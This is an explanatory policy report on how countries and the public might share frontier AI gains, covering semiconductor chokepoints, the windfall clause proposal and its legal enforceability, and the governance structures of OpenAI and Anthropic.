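The Netherlands and Japan could threaten to stop supplying things that American AI companies depend on, though they can't credibly threaten to overtake the United States in AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how few suppliers there are at each stage of production, using an index that regulators apply to mergers. The index adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

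Frontier AI models score only about 1,150 by usage, and cloud computing scores 1,410. The inputs to chipmaking score much higher.

| Input | What it does | Score | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography machines | Print the finest circuit patterns on chips | 10,000 | ASML, in the Netherlands |
| Gallium | A metal used in some semiconductors | About 9,800 | China |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processors and memory into one unit | 8,100 | TSMC, in Taiwan |
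| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to AI chips quickly | 4,174 | Three firms, two of them South Korean |

Akimitsu argues that the danger for buyers is losing such an input altogether. A higher price would barely matter, because each input is a small part of the cost of the final product. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD estimates that making chips can take more than a thousand steps and that some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Losing one input can stop production even if all the others are available. Japanese companies are important suppliers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits.

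These threats would take effect at different speeds. A chipmaker cut off from new lithography machines could keep using its old ones, so the main damage would come over several years as it failed to expand. A chipmaker that lost its supply of photoresist would have to stop when its stocks ran out. Neither embargo would switch off the chips already running in data centres. A leader that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage within a year might decide it could wait out either embargo.

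### When leverage matters most

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, described four possible futures for middle powers in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. The futures differ in how fast frontier AI advances and in how much better the best systems are than open-source or other cheap alternatives. They are called "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World".

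In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and the leaders are far ahead. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, and the American lead over China grows rapidly. The US government then has the means and the motive to restrict foreign access, as it briefly did in June 2026. A country that lost access would have no cheap alternative that was nearly as good, as it would if the gap were small. Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that a position in the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI poses the largest risks to middle powers.

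That is a good reason to want such leverage, but middle powers may lose their chokepoints soonest in the future where they need them most.

### Could the suppliers carry out the threat?

An essay from the research organisation Forethought proposes a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which allies would keep supplying chips to the United States in return for continued access to its best AI. To make Washington take the deal seriously, allies would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The essay concedes that this is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable, but argues that allies without another source of frontier AI would have little choice about accepting American terms.

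Washington already limits that alternative. American pressure prevents the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, reports that Congress is advancing a bill meant to stop sales of less advanced ones too. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), US export rules also cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. So the United States has had more success than the Netherlands in using ASML as a chokepoint.

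Switching sides would also be risky. An ally that left the United States because it distrusted American promises would have to rely on China's promises instead, and Chatham House describes alignment with either superpower as a bet that it will remain willing and able to provide access over the long term.

The United States could also retaliate. Brookings expects that even a cautious attempt by middle powers to build AI capacity together could lead Washington to restrict sales of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. If Japan embargoed supplies to American chipmaking, it could lose the chips it needs for its own programme.

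Brookings advises middle powers not to treat their supplies as leverage, arguing that mutual dependence already gives both sides a reason for restraint and that open threats would invite a confrontation. But that restraint still depends on the leader knowing that its suppliers could cut it off, and allies can keep that ability without threatening to use it.

Farrell objects that when many countries follow this strategy, all of them end up less secure, because each country's attempt to control more chokepoints makes the others feel threatened and respond in kind. If a recipient does this, likely responses from the leader include replacing its suppliers sooner and trying to take control of them. Farrell quotes a *New Yorker* article about a scenario by European researchers in which the Pentagon comes to regard losing control of ASML's machines as a threat on the scale of nuclear proliferation.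 Washington might then try to impose joint governance on the company.

The threat is also of limited use against China. The Dutch already withhold ASML's best machines from it, so they cannot punish a broken Chinese promise by cutting off those sales. They could only offer to allow sales as a reward.

### Could AI replace the suppliers?

A chokepoint lasts only until the leader can replace what it lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American chipmaker has enough stock and equipment to keep going for one year after a foreign supplier cuts it off, and that the United States would need five years to build a substitute. The cutoff would then do four years of damage. If AI shortened the time needed to build a substitute to one year, the cutoff would do no damage.

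There is some reason to expect substitutes eventually. Akimitsu found that mineral refining is much more geographically concentrated than the deposits themselves. Gallium, for example, is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, which are common. China's position comes from the refineries it has built, so other countries could build them too.

Lithography is harder to replicate. ASML's best machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second and collect the resulting light with mirrors that even a nanometre of debris would ruin. Developing them took decades of research. AI might greatly shorten the design work, but engineers or robots would still have to make the parts, assemble the machines, and find out why the first ones failed. A leader with advanced robotics and many factories could do this much faster than one with only excellent software. The Netherlands' bargaining power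 depends heavily on how much faster, which nobody knows.

Forethought gives a broader reason for optimism, which is that AI has to be combined with factories, physical labour, expert know-how and established business relationships to create economic value, and most of these are outside the United States. Middle powers with continued access to frontier AI might therefore stay economically important for a long time. However, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that if companies from the superpowers automate large parts of middle powers' economies, those countries will lose significant diplomatic leverage. A country whose factories would stop working if an American company withdrew its software is in a poor position to threaten the United States with an embargo.

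A bargain with a supplier could unravel, as cash deals do in Stafford and Trager's model. A supplier that expects the leader to replace it has reason to use its leverage early, and a leader that expects this has reason to replace it sooner. A more durable bargain would keep the leader's dependence constant, for instance by having it agree not to build its own lithography industry. Such an industry would be difficult to hide, but a government that saw lithography as vital to its security would be reluctant to sign.

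Forethought accepts that a chips-for-access deal might lapse once the United States had superintelligence, and points out that allies will lose leverage the longer they wait. If the Dutch government expected ASML's machines to be replaceable by 2032, it would do better to trade them now for chips and trained engineers in the Netherlands than for a promise of access in 2035.

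## The windfall clause: a contract to give away extreme profits

Most recipients have no lithography machines to trade, so they might do better with a promise that a court would enforce, if a company made it early enough. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract that an AI company would sign before it had much prospect of enormous profits. The contract would bind the company to donate part of any profits above a set share of world output (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year).

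The amount owed would rise in bands, like income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues gave these rates as an illustration and expected others to improve on them.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made profits that year equal to about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band.

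Suppose a company makes $11 trillion in 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues use an OECD projection of $268 trillion for world output in that year, in 2010 dollars, so the company's profits would be 4.1% of the total. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $8.32 trillion, which is $1.664 trillion.

The company would owe about $1.69 trillion, or 15% of its profits. If world output were only $110 trillion, the same profits would reach the top of the 20% band and the company would owe about $1.99 trillion. If transformative AI made the world economy much larger than the OECD projected, the company would owe less.

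A trigger based on profits may also come late. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an AI monopoly whose profits, even if fully taxed, are at first too small to make up for the wages workers lose. The profits become large enough only when AI is much more productive. Workers who lost their jobs early would get little or nothing from a clause that takes 0% or 1% until profits are extreme.

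### Why a company might sign

A company might sign the clause because the promise costs little while a windfall is distant and unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060, the amount due on annual profits of $5 trillion. Discounting future costs by 10% a year, they valued the commitment at about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

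In return, the company might win over customers, recruit idealistic engineers and make governments less inclined to seize its assets. A loose precedent is Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, which made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it began to fear nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

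The commitment gets more expensive as the windfall gets closer. If the same company had a 10% chance of owing $488 billion a year starting in five years, the same method would value its commitment at about $288 billion. A leading developer that signed now might give up a large part of what its investors think they own, whereas a company that signed in 2019 would have given up only a small chance of a very large profit.

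This also affects whether directors may legally sign. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors' business decisions but expect donations to be reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, courts have used the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues put that limit at 10% of taxable income, which a payment of 15% of profits would exceed. They reply that a court should judge the commitment by its expected cost at signing, as it would share options. The options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year it was valued at $100 million, later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. This defence is strong if the commitment is worth $649 million, but much weaker if it is worth $288 billion.

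Shareholders would find the clause hard to undo after its first few years. They would normally have three years to sue, counted from the signing because Delaware courts do not treat each payment under an existing contract as a new wrong.

The other party to the contract would be a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. The distributor should take on some duties in return, such as setting up aid programmes, because courts enforce an exchange of promises more readily than a promise of a gift, though American courts often enforce pledges to charities. In England, the parties could also avoid this problem by signing a formal deed, according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis its author shelved in 2023. The small payments in the 1% band would also help, since a company that had made them for years could hardly claim it never meant to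 be bound.

### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three bodies that could distribute the money. One is a fund whose expert managers give grants to the projects that do the most for human welfare. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and poor infrastructure. The grant-making fund's managers could come from different countries and have no power to approve grants that mainly benefit their own, to stop one country from capturing the fund. Its charter could also let an outside body sue the managers for misusing the money.

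The clause does not fix a share for foreign countries, although O'Keefe and colleagues treat worldwide distribution as the sensible default. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if an American company paid everyone in the world equally, about 96% of the money would go abroad. $1.69 trillion a year split among 10 billion people is $169 each, which would help the Kenyan farmer but not make him rich. If it all went to the poorest billion, each would get $1,690 a year.

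An organisation called the Windfall Trust has taken up the idea. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity, and it would pay a basic income to the poorest people first. It has no windfall to distribute yet. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* includes the trust's national working groups in a list of policy projects, but this is a much smaller commitment than signing a windfall clause.

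The company's home government could still tax the profits first, because a private contract cannot override tax law. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause but a poor national one should not, and that an independent body could decide whether a given tax qualified. Congress would not have to accept that body's decision. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) gives a moral reason for restraint, which is that the host country does not have the only legitimate claim to profits that people in many countries may have helped to create.

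### Could a clause make the race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found a reason other than generosity for companies to sign. They added the clause to an earlier model of an AI race, in which each company decides how much capability to sacrifice for safety, and the company with the most capability left wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that the world avoids a disaster that would destroy the technology's value for everyone.

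A company's "enmity" measures how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). When companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster.

If the winner must give away a share τ of its prize, losing becomes less painful and companies cut fewer corners. The clause multiplies enmity by

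(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d measures how much companies dislike the causes that receive the donation, on the same scale as enmity. The table continues the example with d at 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

| Share of prize pledged | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
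| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Even the winner is better off with a clause, because part of a safe prize is worth more than all of a prize that will probably be destroyed. The winner does best by pledging about 65%, the smallest pledge that eliminates the risk of disaster.

Signing can also make sense before anyone knows who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two companies both gain by pledging the entire prize, as long as they consider donating it no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. They gain more when the race is more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when companies deploy AI. In that model, if rivals split the prize equally, none has a reason to deploy early just to avoid coming second.

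Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company is bound alone. They also assume that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. They call a clause signed early credible because companies would usually still prefer it to no clause after learning who is ahead.

That covers only the race. Afterwards, the winner no longer needs its rivals to be careful, and in the 65% case it could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by refusing to pay. If the rivals expected this, they would race as though nobody had signed, and safety would fall back to 0.4. A company with a big enough lead might want to leave the agreement before the race ends. If its lead is at least as large as its enmity, it can be completely safe without a clause, so signing one only costs it money. This is the same power shift as before, and the model's result depends on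 someone outside the model making the winner pay.

### Ways out of the contract

If a company owed $1.69 trillion for one year, it would gain by spending any smaller amount to escape that payment. If winning in court would end the obligation permanently, it could rationally spend several trillion. The people drafting the clause today might have a budget of $10 million, and they would have to anticipate every loophole that the company's lawyers, or its AI, could find decades later.

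Courts have little experience with contests this unequal. In the 1990s McDonald's reportedly spent millions suing two British campaigners for libel. The campaigners had about £30,000 and no legal aid, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that their trial had been unfair. The imbalance in that case was a few hundred to one, while $1.69 trillion against $10 million is 169,000 to one.

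But legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers, another trillion dollars would do little to help a weak case. The distributor's own resources matter more. Billions of individual beneficiaries would struggle to organise a lawsuit, but one or a few well-funded distributors with a clear right to sue would have the means and the motive. The contract could require the company to pay the distributors' legal fees. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving distributors access to any AI that would help the company in court.

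Instead of fighting the contract, the company could try to keep its profits out of reach. O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to the simplest methods:

- **Moving profits to a subsidiary or parent company.** The clause can cover the whole corporate group and count its profits together.
- **Paying everything out as dividends first.** Companies may pay dividends only from what is left after their debts, and the donation would be a debt.
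- **Selling the AI to a company that has not signed.** The sale price would itself count as profit.

The last answer works less well if the company acts early. Suppose it transfers a promising AI unit to an outside company in exchange for shares, which it passes on to its own investors. If the unit later earns trillions, the investors collect them without owing anything under the clause. The distributor would have to prove that the unit was already extremely valuable when the deal was made, and the company would insist that it wasn't.

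A company could also hold down its profits by spending heavily on research or expansion. The clause could instead be tied to the company's market value, which managers can't easily lower without angering shareholders. But then the company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

The main concern in *England & Wales & Windfalls* is that a lack of adequate remedies for breach could make the clause practically unenforceable. If the company had already reported windfall profits, the court could add up what it owed. But if the company broke the contract before the windfall, for example by giving away the unit, the judge would have to estimate the value of the lost chance of future payments. English courts award nothing for losses they consider too speculative, and a judge could easily take that view of a claim that one business will soon earn more than 1% of world output.

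The judge could instead order the company to carry out the contract. English courts often refuse when money would be an adequate substitute, or when the order would force the company to break a deal with a buyer who had acted in good faith. The contract could send disputes about value to a panel of experts and require notice before the company transfers any AI. These measures would reduce the problem, but a company with good legal advice might still find it cheaper to break the contract than to keep it.

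Competition law poses a smaller problem. If many developers signed and advertised it, British regulators might treat the clause as an anticompetitive arrangement, which would make it void. *England & Wales & Windfalls* calls this unlikely but advises companies not to publicise their signatures heavily or urge rivals to join. Companies that followed this advice would lose much of the goodwill that was supposed to make signing worthwhile. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the proposal by Bova and colleagues, which needs every competitor to sign.

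### Shares instead of a promise

Investors may prefer companies that have not signed the clause. If so, the clause would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage and make the others more likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that if the clause unavoidably created bad incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

One tentative solution is for the company to give the distributor shares or share options, and to offer new investors a class of shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. But someone still has to bear the cost of the donation. If new investors are exempt, the company can raise money easily, but it can also keep issuing exempt shares until the clause covers almost nothing. Without an exemption, new investors will pay less for their shares.

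The better argument for using shares is that they would make the clause easier to enforce. The company could give the distributor convertible bonds today, which would turn into shares if profits crossed the threshold. The distributor would then be a part-owner, and the company could not easily withhold its dividends without withholding other shareholders' too. An English court might also be more willing to order a company to hand over a unique class of shares than to order it to pay cash it had promised.

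O'Keefe and colleagues would make these shares non-voting to avoid legal complications. The arrangement would therefore still be benefit sharing rather than power sharing, because the distributor would get money without any say over the AI.

### A company richer than its judges' country

A judge relies on officials to freeze bank accounts, seize property and arrest directors who disobey. Wealth alone does not protect a company from them. Police could still enter the London offices of a company with profits of $11 trillion, more than twice what the British economy now produces in a year. But the government might not send them if its hospitals and army ran on the company's AI, or if the company had bought enough politicians. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a signatory might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, and that no contract can fully prevent this. They suggest choosing courts with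 wide reach, so that a distributor that lost in one country might still collect in another.

A state that had taken over the company would be harder still to sue. It could change the law that governed the contract, or claim immunity in foreign courts. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that other countries would object if a state nationalised a company that had promised them money, but those countries would need some way to penalise the state. Former shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company, won awards of more than $50 billion against Russia in 2014. Russia refused to pay, and their lawyers have spent years pursuing its assets abroad. A distributor with a judgment against the United States or China would face a more powerful state than Russia.

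The clause is therefore most useful if a company becomes extraordinarily rich while its government still controls it and respects contracts. That outcome may be likely, but the clause is less useful if a leading company or state no longer needs anyone's consent.

### What developers have offered instead

No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. The question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed at the start of 2025 with the answer no, an outcome forecasters had given a 99% chance. OpenAI helped fund the original research and capped its investors' returns for some years, but the cap was part of the company's own structure, not a contract with outsiders.

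OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) covers the clause's history up to its removal. The case is a warning for distributors, because two parties can always agree to drop a term before it takes effect. A distributor short of money might accept a modest payment now to release a company from a distant obligation worth trillions.

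By 2026 the discussion had moved from donations to public ownership. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April. The fund would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the money would come from, though Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested a 2.5% tax on companies above a certain valuation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI has also offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its own shares.

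President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted it to take 50%. Stan pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that no legal mechanism for such a scheme existed. Tech Times reported in *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) that Anthropic, which Trump also named, was "sitting it out".

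A 5% stake has two advantages over a windfall clause. It gains value at once, even if profits aren't extreme, and the company can't break its promise once it has transferred the shares. With world output at $268 trillion, 5% of profits would exceed the donation under the clause until profits reached about $3.4 trillion a year, after which the donation would be larger.

The stake also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of an AI company profits from treating it leniently (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want this, as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

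The main defect of these plans for the rest of the world is that they would pay only Americans. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Split among everyone on Earth, it would be about $5 each, but nobody in Washington has proposed that. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues that could have the same limit. Governments would sell permits to build compute and robots and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits, because they would pay before they built anything. But foreigners would benefit only if their own governments had permits to sell or a treaty gave them a share.

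Some designs do include foreigners. Dennis and colleagues mention a multilateral fund, or an "AI Growth Bond", that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund could buy shares on the market like any other investor, so it would not need a company to promise anything. But it would need a great deal of money, and the countries that would gain the most from it are the least able to contribute.

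## Developers' charters and ownership structures

A company can also write a promise to share into its charter and ownership structure, without requiring anything from the recipients in return. How far they can trust the promise depends largely on who can amend it, who can sue to enforce it and who gains if it lapses. OpenAI has the longest record to judge by.

In a 2015 email quoted in Not For Private Gain, Altman suggested setting up an AI project so that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". OpenAI began as a nonprofit that December, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk and other entrepreneurs. Murray and Andhov (2026) write in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that OpenAI promised to develop AGI for the benefit of all humanity and to let others use its models, code and research freely.

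### A duty to humanity

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must by law put someone else's interests first, and that person can usually sue if the fiduciary doesn't. Humanity can't sue, and OpenAI named nobody to sue on humanity's behalf. The company still presented the Charter as binding. Clark (2018), then an OpenAI employee and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told the US Congress in the month OpenAI published the Charter that it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission".

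The Charter is not a contract, so OpenAI can rewrite it whenever it likes. Its pledge to stop competing with a safer project that got close to AGI first was easy to make in 2018, when AGI seemed far off. By April 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI, and helping such a rival win could have cost OpenAI's shareholders a lot of money. Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that Altman left the pledge out of the principles he published that month. The closest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI would decide when this was necessary, and it would not have to stop competing. The new principles also omit the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity.

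OpenAI's Charter was still on its website in late June 2026, with the pledge intact, two months after the new principles came out. But in its policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. Anyone trying to hold the company to the pledge could quote the Charter, but OpenAI could reply that its principles had since changed.

This flexibility has a reasonable defence. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and now considers that worry misplaced. The opposite mistake, releasing too much, would be worse. If OpenAI had bound itself in 2015 to publish everything it built, it might now have to release models that could help someone create a new pathogen. A company needs to change its methods as it learns, but it has less need to decide alone whether it can change what it owes other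 people. Altman promised only to be transparent about such changes, not to ask for anyone's agreement.

OpenAI has also rewritten the mission statement in its US tax filings six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Its filings for 2016 to 2023 included the aim that AI's benefits should be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In the filing for 2024, the mission is only to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Most of the criticism was about the loss of the word "safely", but people hoping for a share of the gains have more reason to worry about the loss of "evenly". AI could make Americans a hundred times richer and Kenyans 5% richer and still benefit all of humanity. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

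### From a profit cap to a shareholding

In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns to at most 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. With the full hundredfold limit, Microsoft could have earned $100 billion on its first $1 billion, so if that investment had produced $150 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion. Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion. If the same limit had applied to all of it, Microsoft could have kept $1.3 trillion before the nonprofit received anything from Microsoft's returns.

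OpenAI needed money from the investors who stood to gain from removing the cap on their returns. In late 2024, investors gave it $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured to let them own uncapped shares. The public, which would have benefited from the cap, had no comparable leverage.

But OpenAI also had to satisfy the state attorneys general who oversee it. It first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after nearly a year of negotiations with them in all. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company. Microsoft got 27%, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47%.

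The settlement also preserved some of the nonprofit's authority. Gioino (2026) explains in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and that its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions. The attorneys general also require the Foundation to focus on safety and security. None of these conditions requires the Foundation to spend anything outside the United States.

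Whether the Foundation got a good deal depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. As an invented example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion and their returns were capped at 100 times that amount, so they could keep the first $1 trillion.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
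| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is better for the nonprofit until returns reach about $1.35 trillion, and the cap is better after that. This is a strong argument for the stake, because few companies in history have been worth that much, and the Foundation can sell shares or borrow against them long before a cap would have paid anything. At a valuation of $850 billion, its 26% stake is worth $221 billion.

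The cap would have been better for the public if OpenAI had built transformative AI and kept most of the profits, which is the future its promises were about. OpenAI announced that the Foundation would receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. That would narrow the gap, but the Foundation would still not have a claim on everything above a limit. Its 26% stake can also shrink. If OpenAI issued a quarter more shares to raise money and the Foundation bought none of them, the stake would fall to about 21%.

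The conditions could change. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Both attorneys general answer to voters in their own states, who may care more about local jobs than about what the Foundation does for people abroad.

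### Guardians who tried to use their power

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. But nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the board in charge of a company with almost no staff. Altman was back within five days, and a new board took over.

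Fried and Idan Reiter compare this with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop their Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream. Boycotts, lawsuits and heavy losses for Unilever's shareholders followed. The next year, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

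Fried and Reiter conclude that such guardians can harm both investors and their own cause at once. The evidence is limited because only three companies have tried the arrangement, the third being Anthropic. But guardians lost in both cases where they defied the business. Neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted a guardian at the AI companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

AI may reduce employees' bargaining power over the companies that develop it. OpenAI's employees had leverage in 2023 because the company could not run without them. If AI did most of their work, a board that dismissed a chief executive would have less to fear from a walkout. Employees would also lose their best means of pressing the company to keep a promise to share its gains.

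### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024. He argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use the money for its original purpose. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching that trust and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and unwind the for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also asked for Altman's removal from the board (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

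The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI's restructuring to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered questions only about the time limit, so the court never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it.

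Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There was no sign of a ruling by early December 2026. The judge thought substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to depend on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

A company's founding mission tends to change gradually, which makes it hard for anyone relying on that mission to sue in time. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, began charging for a model whose workings it kept secret in 2020, replaced its board in 2023 and gave up its cap on investors' profits in 2025. Someone who sued over the for-profit arm in 2019 would have struggled to show any harm, since the nonprofit was still in charge and would receive any profits above the cap. By the time the harm was easier to show, the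 deadline for suing over the early steps had passed. Murray and Andhov take Musk's case as evidence that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Even Musk, a co-founder, a major donor and the richest person in the world, did not get an answer on whether OpenAI had breached those duties.

### Anthropic's trust

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider more than profit. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and "the long-term benefit of humanity".

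The law lets the directors decide how much weight to give each of these. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors of an ordinary company would have had to accept, even if they thought him the wrong owner, while those of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. The form therefore protects directors who want to put the mission ahead of profit, but does little to make others do so.

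Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence who those directors are. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors. The trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. So if the directors abandoned the company's mission, the trustees could replace most of them.

The trust has no vote on other shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. On general shareholder questions, a different special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote. Public investors split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they buy.

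The trust may also be removable. Fried said before the filing that a large enough majority of investors could end it. He approved, because trustees who can lose their positions are less likely to provoke a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's. For recipients this was a weakness, since investors stood to gain from ending the trust. Power has since shifted towards insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

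For now, Anthropic's promise depends mainly on its founders. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), their special share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. The share's expiry gives some protection against a type shift, because the founders can't simply pass their votes to whoever buys their shares. But if AI transforms the economy within a few years, the founders will probably still be in control then.

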